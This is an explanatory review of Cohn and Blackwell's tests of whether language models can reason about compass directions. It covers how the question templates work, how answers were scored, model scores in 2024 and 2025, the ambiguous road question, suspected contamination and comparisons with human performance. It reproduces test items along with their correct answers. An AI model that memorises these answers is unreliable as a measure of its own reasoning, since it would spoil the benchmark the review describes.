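# Cohn and Blackwell's tests of whether language models can reason about compass directions

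## What the tests ask and how they are scored

The cardinal directions are north, south, east and west, and the intercardinal directions between them are north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west. People use both to read maps, describe routes and reason about where things are. For example, someone standing on the east shore of a lake knows that the water is to the west. In 2024, Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds and Robert Blackwell of the Alan Turing Institute tested whether large language models can reason this way too. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word, and it can answer questions in ordinary language.

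In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (2024), Cohn and Blackwell gave eight models a small test of 100 simple questions and a large test of 5,760 harder ones. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (2025), they gave the large test to 28 models. The best accuracy (share of correct answers) on the large test was 0.60 in the first paper and 0.92 in the second. Both figures are out of date, because several generations of newer models have since replaced those tested.

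### The authors and their question

Cohn came to the subject from logic. He moved to Leeds in 1990 and founded a research group there, according to his University of Leeds staff page, *Professor Anthony (Tony) G Cohn, FREng, FLSW, CEng, CITP*. The group specialises in qualitative spatial reasoning, which works with relations such as "north of" or "part of" instead of coordinates. For example, if the keys are in the drawer and the drawer is in the kitchen, we can conclude without measuring anything that the keys are in the kitchen. The group is best known for the Region Connection Calculus, a formal system for how regions touch, overlap or contain one another. It dates from a 1992 paper by David Randell, Zhan Cui and Cohn, according to the University of Leeds' *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning*. Cohn had also worked on directions, and wrote the 2020 paper *A Logic of Directions*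 with Heshan Du and Natasha Alechina, according to the ML Anthology. He also has a half-time secondment to the Alan Turing Institute, where he evaluates language models.

According to Cohn and Blackwell's contribution statement, Cohn came up with the large test. Blackwell then came up with the small one, wrote the software for both in consultation with Cohn, and ran the evaluations.

Children learn where things are by moving among them, but language models have no bodies and learn only from text. Cohn and Blackwell wanted to know whether models had nonetheless acquired an ability to reason about situations that might occur in the physical world. They chose to test directions because these are a manageable part of that ability and important for navigation and geography. Directions are even more important in some languages, such as Guugu Yimithirr, an Aboriginal language of Australia, which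 has no words for left and right and whose speakers mainly use the cardinal directions to say where things are.

A year earlier, in *Dialectical language model evaluation*, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo (2023) had tested spatial reasoning differently, by questioning chatbots in long conversations and following up on odd replies. They chose spatial reasoning because it should be fairly separate from skill with language and may require a model of the world. In one conversation, they told ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, that point b was to the left of point c and point d was to the right of c. Asked whether b was to the left or right of d, it replied that this was impossible to determine. Such conversations are good for finding failures, but they produce no score for comparing models. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo did not want a score, because they thought averages hide what a model cannot do. They also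 distrusted high scores on published question sets, because the questions may have appeared in a model's training text. The 2024 tests do yield an average, but they use newly written questions, and the questions in the large test vary so regularly that anyone can see where a model fails.

### The small test

The answer to each of the 100 questions in the small test is one of the four cardinal directions. Cohn and Blackwell wrote the questions with ChatGPT, edited them, corrected any wrong answers, and adjusted the set until each direction was the right answer equally often. In one question you have to say which way you are facing if you are watching the sun set (west), and in another, if the South Pole is behind you (north).

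The authors judged that 16 of the questions need only knowledge of the world and that the other 84 need simple reasoning. It is hard to separate the two with confidence from the outside, because a model has probably read many times that the sun sets in the west, and it may also answer correctly from memory when a question seems to require inference. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledged this, and it is one reason they put more weight on the large test. The small test is also easier to pass by luck, because random guessing among four possible answers gives an accuracy of about 0.25.

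### The large test

To avoid writing thousands of questions by hand, Cohn and Blackwell wrote six templates. Each template is a question with slots for the directions, the person and the way of travelling, which a program fills in every permitted combination. Here are the six in short form, with the walker on the east side in each.

| Template | Scene | Where is ...? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, lake | Walking south along the east shore of a lake | the lake | west |
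| T2, lake with turning back | As T1, but the walker then turns round and heads back | the lake | west |
| T3, park | Walking south along the middle of the east side of a park | the bandstand in the centre | west |
| T4, road | Walking south along the east side of a road that runs north to south | the road | west |
| T5, island | Walking south along the east shore of an island | the sea | east |
| T6, island with turning back | As T5, but the walker then turns round and heads back | the sea | east |

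The side can be any of the eight directions. Each side has two possible headings, because a person following an east shore, for example, can go only north or south. There are ten ways of travelling: cycling, driving, hiking, jogging, perambulating, racing, riding, running, unicycling and walking. The sentence can begin with "I am", "we are", "you are", "he is", "she is" or "they are". That makes 6 templates × 8 directions × 2 headings × 10 ways of travelling × 6 grammatical persons = 5,760 questions.

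A little arithmetic shows how to solve them. Put the centre of the lake at (0,0), let the first number grow towards the east and the second towards the north, and place the walker on the east shore at (1,0). The direction from the walker to the lake is the lake's position minus the walker's:

(0,0) − (1,0) = (−1,0)

This is one step west. The walker's heading is a separate pair of numbers, (0,−1) for south or (0,1) for north, and the subtraction doesn't use it. When the walker turns round, the heading changes sign but the position stays the same, so the lake is still to the west. The same subtraction works for the intercardinal directions. If a walker is on the north-east shore at (1,1), the difference is (−1,−1), so the lake is to the south-west.

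The park question works like the lake question, with a bandstand at (0,0). The words "along the middle of" put the walker level with the bandstand. In the road question, if the road runs north to south through (0,0), its nearest point is west of a walker on its east side at (1,0). Only the island question differs, because the water is on the outside. From (1,0), the land lies towards (0,0) and the sea begins in the opposite direction, for example at (2,0). Since (2,0) − (1,0) = (1,0), the sea is to the east.

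So the answer depends only on the side that the question names. It is the opposite direction for a lake, park or road, and the same direction for an island. The walker's heading can distract a model, but it is irrelevant, even when the walker turns back. It would matter if the question were about left and right, because someone walking south along the east shore has the lake on the right, and on the left after turning round. Compass directions do not change when the walker turns, and a model that confuses them with left and right will have trouble with T2 and T6.

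The 5,760 questions are therefore 96 distinct direction problems (6 × 8 × 2), each in 60 wordings (10 × 6). Even 96 overstates the variety, because the two headings always lead to the same answer. The repetition checks whether wording affects a model's answers. Earlier work had found that performance can vary with the grammatical person of a question, and Cohn and Blackwell pointed out that a change of person or vehicle should make no difference to accuracy. A model that places the lake west of a hiker but north of a unicyclist in the same problem has no stable method. But the repetition also means that the test is narrower than its size suggests, since a model that misunderstands one problem can get as many as 60 questions wrong.

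Each of the eight directions is the right answer to 720 questions, so the guess rate, the accuracy expected from random answers, is 0.125. A program that always gave the opposite of the side named would get four of the six templates right and score 0.67, without any information about what an island is. One that always repeated the side named would score 0.33.

Cohn and Blackwell chose these six templates after some informal trials in which ChatGPT and related models answered inaccurately. This is a sensible way to find where models fail, but it tilts the test towards questions that the models of the time found hard, so a score doesn't estimate how well a model would answer direction questions in general. Cohn and Blackwell also did not report how people do on the same questions. They took the right answers to be obvious to a human reader, which seems fair for most of the templates but less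 so for the road question, where a reader might think they should say which way the road runs.

### Putting the questions and marking the answers

The models got no worked examples, which is called zero-shot prompting. Cohn and Blackwell put each question in a new chat so that earlier questions and answers could not influence the next. A fixed instruction before each question told the model to expect a question about directions and listed the eight permitted answers, so the test was in effect multiple-choice. The small test was too, but its list contained only the four cardinal directions, in the version of the instruction printed in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024). The instruction ended with "Please only reply with the answer. No yapping." Cohn and Blackwell included "No yapping" because others had reported that it keeps models brief, but they later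 advised against it because it may keep a model from working through the problem in writing.

The authors also did not ask the models to think step by step, a common way of improving answers. They wanted to measure the models without help from a particular style of prompt. Reasoning models, which existed by the 2025 round, complicated this because developers train them to work through a problem before answering. Such a model can first produce reasoning tokens, the pieces of text it generates while working, and still reply with a single word.

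Cohn and Blackwell set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0, the least random setting, wherever a model allowed it. In the 2025 round they could not set it for OpenAI's o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. Even at 0, the same question can get different answers on different days. Blackwell and colleagues explain that this is partly because a data centre runs a model on many processors that do their work in an unpredictable order, and partly because the arithmetic may differ slightly between machines. They studied six models, and only the one they ran on a single local computer gave identical answers every time once they had fixed the seed, the number from which a program's random choices start.

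A program marked the replies by string matching, comparing their text with that of the correct answer. It ignored capitals, stray punctuation and spaces, so "North East" counted as "north-east". It also accepted a full sentence if the direction was right, but recorded that the model had not followed the instruction. This happened once in the 2024 run of the small test, on a question that placed a duck pond north of a hiker and a town to the hiker's south. The model had to give the pond's direction from the town. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered that the pond was north of the town, and was marked correct. A reply that named no single direction, such as "north-south", counted as wrong.

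Accuracy is then the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. In 2024 the authors ran each model once. In 2025 they ran most of the new models more than once, where the cost allowed, and gave a prediction interval, the range in which the score of a repeated run should fall. Blackwell and colleagues calculate it as

mean ± t × s × √(2/n)

where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a number from a statistical table that depends on n and on how sure one wants to be (they chose 95%). Strictly, the interval is for the average of another n runs. Suppose that three runs score 0.591, 0.592 and 0.593. Then s is 0.001, t is 4.30, and the interval is 0.592 ± 0.0035. With the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed, Blackwell and colleagues found that three runs were nearly always enough to get an interval no wider than 0.01. A narrow interval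 means that the same questions will give much the same score again. It does not tell anyone how the model would do on a seventh template.

### What the tests leave out

Every answer is a compass direction, so the tests do not cover left and right, behind, above, distance, or whether one thing is inside another. The large test also involves only two things at a time, a traveller and a lake or its equivalent, so it does not test composition, which means inferring how x relates to z from how x relates to y and how y relates to z.

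Earlier tests had concentrated on that. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 toy tasks for programs that read text, in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. In its path-finding task, the text might state that the kitchen is north of the hallway and the den is east of the hallway. The program then has to work out that the way from the den to the kitchen is west, then north. In *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) thought such tasks useful for basic training but too simple to capture real-world spatial reasoning. StepGame, a later test, has longer chains of up to ten steps and includes clock-face directions such as "three o'clock". Cohn and Blackwell found its setting "rather artificial" compared with the lakes and parks in their own tests.

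In both of the older tests, the text states how neighbouring things relate, and the difficulty is in linking those statements. The lake question has only one step, but the text never states where the lake is from the walker. The model has to work that out from what it knows about shores, including that the water is to the west of a lake's east shore but to the east of an island's.

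## Scores across models in 2024 and 2025

In spring 2024, Cohn and Blackwell tested eight models from three companies: Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and three successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2025 paper compares 28 models and reuses the 2024 scores for the older ones. Companies have since replaced all of these models several times, so the scores below do not describe current models.

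There seems to be no published run of the large test on 2026 models, although *A Cross-Linguistic Evaluation of Cardinal Direction Reasoning in LLMs* (Gyftou, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) may include one. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested 32 models on a different, more formal set of problems about space and time, some about directions. All the models did better than guessing, but none could consistently answer every question correctly.

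### The 2024 round

All eight models scored above 0.8 on the small test. They answered all 16 knowledge questions correctly and averaged 87% on the 84 simple reasoning questions, which works out to an overall average of about 0.89. On 77 of the 100 questions, every model was correct.

There was only one question that all eight models got wrong. It describes a stadium with a north-facing entrance and a VIP section on the left side, and asks in which direction the VIP section is. The official answer is east, which is right for a visitor walking in, who faces south and has east on the left. All eight models answered west, which is right for someone inside looking out through the entrance, or for anyone who thinks of the stadium itself as facing north. The question doesn't specify a viewpoint, so these answers are weak evidence of how well the models reason.

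The large test was much harder for the models. The best, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.595. The worst, Gemini 1.0 Pro, scored 0.25, twice the rate expected from guessing. The eight models all answered correctly on only 294 of the 5,760 questions (5%) and all answered incorrectly on 628 (11%).

Someone who always named the opposite of the side given would have scored 0.67, beating every model in this round, and would have answered about 400 more questions correctly than GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model could therefore have reached the best score of 2024 by applying this crude rule inconsistently.

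GPT-3.5 Turbo's first place was odd, because GPT-4 Turbo was newer and GPT-4 models usually did better on other tests. Cohn and Blackwell had no explanation. One of them had used the lake and park questions as examples in talks, and they thought the questions might conceivably have reached OpenAI. But this would not explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than the newer model.

Part of the gap may come from replies in the wrong form. The models were told to reply with one of the eight directions. GPT-4 Turbo failed to do so on 618 questions, almost 11% of the test, and got no marks for them. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to do so once. Across all eight models, nine in ten of the replies that broke the instruction were to the road question, which has a separate problem.

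Accuracy also differed a good deal between versions of the same model. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 Turbo twice in seven months, and its accuracy rose by 43% from the first version to the last. This implies that the first version, from June 2023, scored about 0.42.

### The 2025 round

A year later, the best model was o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored 0.92. The share of wrong answers had fallen from 0.40 to 0.08. GPT-4.5, the best of the models without special training in reasoning, scored about 0.83, and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did about as well.

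Cohn and Blackwell counted a model as a reasoning model only if its reported token usage on their questions included reasoning tokens. Besides o1 and R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, which they ran at two effort levels, and o4-mini also qualified. The four best results in the round came from reasoning models.

The most useful comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek-chat, the ordinary model from which DeepSeek trained it. DeepSeek-chat did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it must have scored below 0.60. Cohn and Blackwell called R1's lead over DeepSeek-chat striking. That lead must come from R1's extra training, the reasoning it does before answering, or both.

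Cohn and Blackwell also ran four small models on a laptop. The best of these, Mistral Small 24B, scored 0.41. OLMo 2 had the lowest score of all 28 models, 0.16, barely above the score expected from guessing.

Most models in this round scored 0.9 or more on the small test, so by then it could hardly distinguish between them. In one unusual failure, a small version of R1, running on the laptop at temperature 0, had not finished answering the question about the duck pond after three hours, when the authors stopped it. At its default temperature, it quickly answered correctly.

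Reasoning models were slow and expensive to test. R1 took a median of 34 seconds to reply and o1 took 7 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for GPT-4.5 and 0.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. R1 needed more than 48 hours to answer the large test's questions one after another. A run of o1 cost about $458, or 8 cents a question, and Cohn and Blackwell could afford only one. They left out o1 pro because a single run would have cost about $4,600.

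### What the answer-only instruction did

The instruction to reply only with the answer put the ordinary models at a disadvantage. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so the model can use any intermediate step it has written down. For the island question, a useful step would be to note that the sea is on the outer side of the shore. An ordinary model that followed the instruction had to name a direction straight away, while a reasoning model could still work through the steps first.

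Some of the 0.32 difference between o1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo may come from the instruction, as may some of the difference between R1 and DeepSeek-chat. Neither paper reports a run without the instruction, so it is hard to say how much.

But the instruction can't have made the test impossible for ordinary models. GPT-4.5 replied in under a second, without reasoning tokens, and got every question right on five of the six templates. Unless the questions were in its training data, it could solve them without writing out intermediate steps.

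### The road question

GPT-4.5 got every question from the remaining template, the road question, wrong. In one version, you are on the south side of "a road which runs east to west" and heading east. The question is "In which direction is the road?" The expected answer is north, because the road is north of you. But a reader could also take the question to be about which way the road runs, and answer "east to west". Cohn and Blackwell acknowledged this possible ambiguity in 2024 and suggested adding "from you" to clarify the question, but they kept the old wording in 2025.

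The road template makes up a sixth of the large test but accounts for 368 (59%) of the 628 questions that no model got right in 2024. Another 227 come from the two templates in which the walker turns back, and the other three templates account for the remaining 33.

Many of the wrong replies suggest that the models took the road question to be about how the road runs. The eight models gave 1,762 replies that broke the instruction, and 1,595 of these were to the road question. These 1,595 were phrases such as "north-south" or "east to west", and they made up about a fifth of all replies to that question.

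Every model in the 2025 comparison did worst on the road question, by a wide margin. Cohn and Blackwell accepted that they could have worded it better, but thought the wording alone did not seem to explain the effect. This is plausible, because the instruction lists eight permitted answers and "east to west" is not one of them, so a careful reader should realize that the question is about something else. The road question also includes more directions than the others, since it gives both ends of the road as well as the walker's side and heading, and a model that is merely confused therefore has more wrong answers to choose from.

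Difficulty alone does not explain the models' scores on the road question. Of the seven models that Cohn and Blackwell analysed in detail, o1 did best on it, with 0.55, and GPT-3.5 Turbo came second, with 0.41. GPT-4.5 scored 0, although it did far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on everything else. The models may have interpreted the question differently. Cohn and Blackwell could have checked this by running the question again with "from you" added, but neither paper reports such a run.

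Each of the six templates has 960 questions, so a model's overall score is the average of its six template scores. The o1 model scored 0.92 overall and 0.55 on the road question, so its average on the other five templates was (6 × 0.92 − 0.55) / 5 = 0.99. The same calculation works for the other models.

| | Whole large test | Road question | Other five templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
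| GPT-4.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Always naming the opposite side | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Without the road question, o1 no longer scores higher than GPT-4.5, and both are close to perfect. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores only slightly higher than the crude rule. The progress between the two rounds therefore looks slightly larger than in the headline scores, with a rise of 0.36 instead of 0.32.

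Cohn and Blackwell concluded in 2025 that no model could reason completely reliably about cardinal directions. For o1 and GPT-4.5, that conclusion rests almost entirely on the road question, which they would reword. About 430 of o1's roughly 460 errors were on that question.

### Whether GPT-4.5 had seen the test

Cohn and Blackwell found GPT-4.5's results suspicious and wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on their test. This problem, known as contamination, could have let the model repeat memorized answers.

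GPT-4.5 could have been trained on the test, because Cohn and Blackwell put the questions, the correct answers and the models' replies online in 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Cohn and Blackwell also thought it statistically unlikely that a model would get everything right on five templates and everything wrong on the sixth, since a language model's output is partly random. If a model had a one in a thousand chance of a slip on each question, and the slips were independent, its chance of answering all 4,800 questions on the five templates correctly would be 0.999 to the power of 4,800, or less than 1%.

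A model's errors on the 4,800 questions would probably not be independent, because the questions are 80 direction problems in 60 wordings each. A model with a sound method for a problem will tend to get all 60 wordings right. Like GPT-4.5, o1 did well on these questions, scoring about 0.99.

Contamination also does not easily explain the errors on the road question. The files online include the correct answers, so a model that had memorised them should have got those right too. Random guessing cannot explain the errors either, because it would have produced about 120 correct answers out of 960.

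A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.5 was good at directions but took the road question to be about which way the road runs. A model that does this and must choose from the eight permitted answers will name one end of the road. For a road that runs east to west, it will say "east" or "west" when the expected answer is "north" or "south", so it will always be 90 degrees off. All of GPT-4.5's errors fit this explanation. Its answers were 90 degrees off 91% of the time, and the rest of the time it described the road, with replies such as "north-south".

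The other reading of the road question explains both the perfect scores and the zero, and seems more likely than contamination. Contamination is still possible, for example if the training data contained some of the questions without the file of answers. A new template that had never been online would be a better test of whether the model could reason about directions or had only memorised the questions.

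### How much a score varies

The scores also depend on how and where someone runs the model. In October 2024, Blackwell and colleagues gave both tests to six models, up to 30 times each, first with the default settings and then with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. On the large test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.55 with the default settings and 0.59 with the temperature and seed fixed. In the 2024 round, Cohn and Blackwell had also found that its accuracy fell as they raised the temperature in steps from 0 towards 2. Near 2, the service returned so many error messages that testing became impractical.

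A model's score can also depend on which company's service runs it. Blackwell and colleagues ran the small test on GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's Azure service and 90 times through OpenAI's own. The average scores were 0.833 and 0.840. The difference is less than one question in a hundred, but with this many runs, a gap at least that large would appear only about 1.3% of the time if the two services performed the same (p = 0.013). Both services' documentation listed the same model version, so users had no reason to expect a difference.

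Gaps of this size do not affect the main results, but they matter when two models have similar scores. They are a good reason to record the exact version, settings and supplier.

Repeating a run shows how much a score moves by chance. The prediction interval that Blackwell and colleagues used has this general form:

mean ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here n is the number of runs already done and m is the number of future runs whose average is being predicted. The authors set m equal to n, which gives the √(2/n) in their simpler version. For a single future run, m is 1, which makes the interval after three runs about 41% wider, because √(1/3 + 1) is 1.15 and √(2/3) is 0.82.

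Larger tests give steadier scores because lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out. If the answers were independent, chance variation would shrink with the square root of the number of questions, and scores on the large test would be seven to eight times as steady as those on the small one. The large test did need fewer repeats in practice: with the default settings, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo reached an interval narrower than 0.01 on it within four runs.

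The formula needs at least two runs because a single score has no standard deviation, so the 2024 scores and o1's 0.92 have no interval. Judging by the models that Cohn and Blackwell did run repeatedly, a second run would probably have changed these scores only slightly. The choice of questions matters more. Leaving out the road question would raise o1's score by 0.07 and GPT-4.5's by 0.17, an effect that repeating the same 5,760 questions would not show.

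## Patterns in the errors and what the authors make of them

In both rounds, the models made more errors on certain directions and on questions in which the walker turns back. Their errors also varied with irrelevant details, such as whether the walker is "he" or "she". Cohn and Blackwell treated these patterns as evidence about whether the models were reasoning. The figures below are for models from 2024 and 2025, which companies have since replaced.

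### Intercardinal directions

Every model in the 2025 comparison except GPT-4.5 did better overall when the right answer was a cardinal direction than when it was an intercardinal one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best model of 2024, still did well against the others on the cardinal directions a year later, but the intercardinal ones lowered its overall score. GPT-4.5 got the road questions wrong and all the others right. Each direction is the answer equally often within a template, so GPT-4.5 must have scored 5/6 on all eight directions.

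Individual directions sometimes went against the general pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had an accuracy of 0.825 on the 720 questions whose answer was south-east, but only 0.614 on the 720 whose answer was north. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had almost the same imbalance (0.801 and 0.607).

Cohn and Blackwell suggested that the intercardinal directions may confuse a language model because their English names consist of two words. This can only be part of the explanation, because Claude Sonnet did better on a two-word direction than on "north", and GPT-4.5 had no trouble with two-word names. Finnish and Estonian have single-word names for these directions, so the idea can be tested, and Gyftou and colleagues have since compared languages.

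People are also worse with oblique directions than with horizontal and vertical ones, which psychologists call the oblique effect. Cohn and Blackwell mentioned this but did not suggest that the models' errors have the same cause. Their caution seems right, since the human effect may come from how the nervous system works, and the models were given only text.

Nearly all of o1's errors were on the road question, and most involved intercardinal directions, so it must have struggled mainly with roads that run diagonally, such as from north-east to south-west.

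### Turning back

The two templates in which the walker turns back, T2 and T6, were especially hard for the 2024 models. Cohn and Blackwell reported 129 T6 (island) questions (13%) and 98 T2 (lake) questions (10%) that no model solved. The share was about 1% for the lake, park and island questions in which the walker does not turn back.

The effect was smaller by 2025. Cohn and Blackwell analysed seven models in detail. GPT-4.5 got both templates completely right, and the other six did slightly worse on T2 than on T1.

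Cohn and Blackwell took these results to mean that the models have difficulty with turning back. One plausible reason is that the models confuse compass directions with left and right. But the turn also makes the question longer and adds a phrase about "the direction you came from", and either could distract a model. A version in which the walker stops to tie a shoelace would help separate these explanations, but neither paper includes such a version.

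GPT-3.5 Turbo's results don't fit a simple tendency to reverse the answer after a turn. It scored about the same on the lake and island questions without a turn, but with a turn it scored higher on T6 than on T2. Such a tendency would probably have lowered both scores by about the same amount.

### Lopsided confusions

Some models confused opposite directions much more often one way than the other. In 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "north" 138 times when the answer was south, but "south" only 10 times when the answer was north. GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" 212 times when the answer was west, or on 29% of those questions, and never answered "west" when the answer was east.

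This is strange because the test includes each lake scene both as it is and rotated by half a turn, which swaps north with south and east with west but leaves the problem otherwise the same. A model that used only the positions of the walker and the lake should find both versions equally hard. Cohn and Blackwell made the same point about o1, whose confusions were also lopsided.

Cohn and Blackwell had no good explanation for why the models favoured certain directions. Some of the 2024 models leaned towards south or west. If unsure models simply fell back on "north" and "east" because those words were more common in the training text, all the models would probably have leaned the same way.

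Cohn and Blackwell also looked at how far off the wrong answers were. They had expected models to confuse lakes with islands, which gives an answer 180 degrees off. This was the most common error for o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the two versions of Claude Sonnet. For eleven other models it was 90 degrees, and Cohn and Blackwell took this to suggest that the confusion was not systematic.

That doesn't follow, because at least two systematic mistakes produce errors of 90 degrees. A model that gives the walker's heading instead of the lake's direction is always 90 degrees off, and so is one that answers the road question with one end of the road. But random errors would also be 90 degrees off twice as often as 180, because two of the seven wrong directions are at right angles to the correct one and only one is opposite. Counting the errors on each template would help to distinguish systematic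 mistakes from random ones.

### Person, gender and way of travelling

In 2024, the models did best on questions in the second person, which began with "You are", then on those in the first person, and then on those in the third. Cohn and Blackwell found little difference between the ten ways of travelling, and thought the small differences might reflect how often the words appear in training text. These results pooled six models, so opposite patterns in different models could have cancelled out.

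In 2025, Cohn and Blackwell compared seven models separately and found that the accuracy of some varied considerably with the way of travelling. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with walking and hiking and worst with unicycling, racing and driving. This fits the idea that models do better with activities that are common in their training text, since people presumably write more about walking round lakes than about unicycling round them. But o1 did best with hiking, although "walking" is probably the more common word. Cohn and Blackwell suggested that "hiking" may appear more often alongside compass directions, for example in trail instructions. They offered this explanation after seeing the result and did not check it against any text.

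GPT-3.5 Turbo also did worse on questions with "she is" than on those with "he is", as did some other models. Cohn and Blackwell called this a possible slight gender bias, perhaps from biased training data. The problems were the same for both pronouns, so the "she" questions were not harder. But the gap may not come from an association between men and navigation. If a model is almost undecided between "east" and "west", any small change in wording may change its answer. A real bias should reappear on new templates, but neither paper tested this.

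The stronger models' scores depended less on wording. The best five of the seven models, including o1, scored about the same for each grammatical person. GPT-4.5's score depended only on the template, so it must have scored exactly 5/6 for every grammatical person and every way of travelling.

### How long the reasoning models worked

The o1 model used more reasoning tokens when the answer was an intercardinal direction, and the number varied more between questions. Among the cardinal directions, it used the fewest for north and the most for east, and among the intercardinal ones, the fewest for north-west and the most for south-west. The other reasoning models also used more tokens on intercardinal directions. Cohn and Blackwell treated the counts as a rough measure of effort and reasoned that intercardinal directions take more effort because each is defined in terms of two cardinal ones.

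R1, o1 and o3-mini (at high effort) typically used noticeably more tokens on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. The difference was slight for o4-mini, which used a very large number of tokens on a few questions it got right.

This doesn't mean that longer reasoning caused the errors, because a hard question can lead to both more work and more mistakes. Nearly all of o1's errors were about roads, so its token counts may reflect little more than extra processing of a badly worded question, possibly to choose between two readings.

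### The argument from irrelevant wording

Cohn and Blackwell's main argument about reasoning is that a model would do equally well with "he" and "she", and with hiking and unicycling, if it worked out the answer from the walker's position. The models did not, which implies that they were not truly reasoning, or at least not always.

In both papers, Cohn and Blackwell concluded that no model could reason reliably about cardinal directions but that all showed "some capacity for spatial reasoning". They singled out o1 in 2025.

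Cohn and Blackwell wrote in 2025 that no model fully generalised across grammatical persons and ways of travelling. This claim fits the weaker models best, since GPT-4.5's accuracy did not depend on either. They may have discounted that result because they suspected that OpenAI had trained the model on the test.

Consistency doesn't prove reasoning either. A model that had memorised all the answers would give the same ones however the questions were worded, and so would a program that always named the opposite of the side given. If that program also had an exception for islands, it would get a perfect score. A model is unlikely to have learned exactly this rule from ordinary text, but even a perfect score would leave some doubt about how a model reached its answers.

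The claim that every model showed some capacity for spatial reasoning is also doubtful for the weakest ones. It rests on their having beaten the guess rate of 0.125, and OLMo 2 did so by only 0.035. If its 5,760 answers were independent, the standard error from guessing would be

√(0.125 × 0.875 / 5,760) = 0.004

and a lead of 0.035 would be far too large to put down to luck. But the test has only 96 distinct problems. If OLMo 2 tended to give the same answer to all 60 wordings of a problem, the standard error would be closer to √(0.125 × 0.875 / 96) = 0.034, about the size of its lead. And a program that simply repeated the side named would score 0.33, well above OLMo 2.

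The evidence for o1 is much better. The model answered about 99% of the questions outside the road template correctly, which required it to treat lakes and islands differently.

### How people do on similar questions

The argument assumes that a reasoner would ignore irrelevant details, but people often don't. Cohn and Blackwell reported no human scores. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), two psychologists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday situations, some of them about compass directions. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. People scored 0.58 on compass questions about nearby things, such as a painting or a box, and 0.64 on those about distant places, such as Chicago.

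Some of the questions closely resemble T2 and T6. In one, a box is east of a man called Ali, Ali turns around, and you have to say whether the box is now east or west of him. It is still east, but only 36% of people answered correctly. These are the results for seven such questions:

| Before Ali turns around | Share of people who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The box is north of Ali | 0.65 |
| The box is south of Ali | 0.38 |
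| The box is east of Ali | 0.36 |
| The painting is east of Ali | 0.31 |
| Milwaukee is north of Ali | 0.50 |
| Milwaukee is south of Ali | 0.64 |
| Milwaukee is east of Ali | 0.33 |

Studdiford and Lupyan listed these among the questions on which people or one of the models did especially well or badly, so the questions are not a representative sample. Each got only about 18 answers on average, so the differences between rows may be partly chance. But scores well below 0.5 suggest that many people were making the same mistake rather than guessing. One reason may be that people expect any detail mentioned in a question to matter, and so assume that turning around must change the answer. Models could make the same mistake for the same reason.

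Carelessness does not fully explain people's errors. Studdiford and Lupyan gave the questions to a second group of 70 people and later repeated the ones each person had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes again, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

We can't tell from these results how people would do on the large test, which offers eight answers and requires some knowledge of shores. People might also find a lake easier than a painting, because it suggests an outdoor scene, where compass directions are more natural. Still, the results make it hard to argue that anyone whose answers depend on irrelevant details cannot reason. Studdiford and Lupyan pointed out that by this standard people don't really reason either, a conclusion they considered dubious.

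The researchers think that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching, responding to the whole content of a question and not just its abstract structure. As evidence, they examined the attention heads of Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model. Attention heads carry information from one word to another. Some responded mainly to the relation, such as "north of", and others mainly to the things named, such as a painting or a mountain. When the researchers switched off the heads that responded to the things named, the model's answers became much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to the relation had less effect.

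So a model can represent a relation correctly and still give answers that depend on irrelevant content. Psychologists similarly distinguish people's competence, what they are able to do, from their performance, what they do on a given occasion. For example, Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier work by Lupyan in which people who could state the rule for even numbers sometimes judged 798 to be odd. We would say that these people had some grasp of the rule but applied it unreliably. The inconsistencies that Cohn and Blackwell found likewise support their conclusion that the models were unreliable, but not the stronger claim that the models were not reasoning at all.

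Human performance is also a low standard for stronger models. Across all of Studdiford and Lupyan's questions, people scored 0.71, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. Both models are now out of date. DeepSeek-R1 also tended to reason for longer on questions that people found harder, even among questions of the same kind.

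## Later tests with formal direction problems and other languages

No question in the large test requires a model to combine two directions. Two later studies test this with a formal system called the Cardinal Direction Calculus. Their best scores are close to perfect, but companies have since replaced the 2024 and 2025 models that achieved them.

### The Cardinal Direction Calculus

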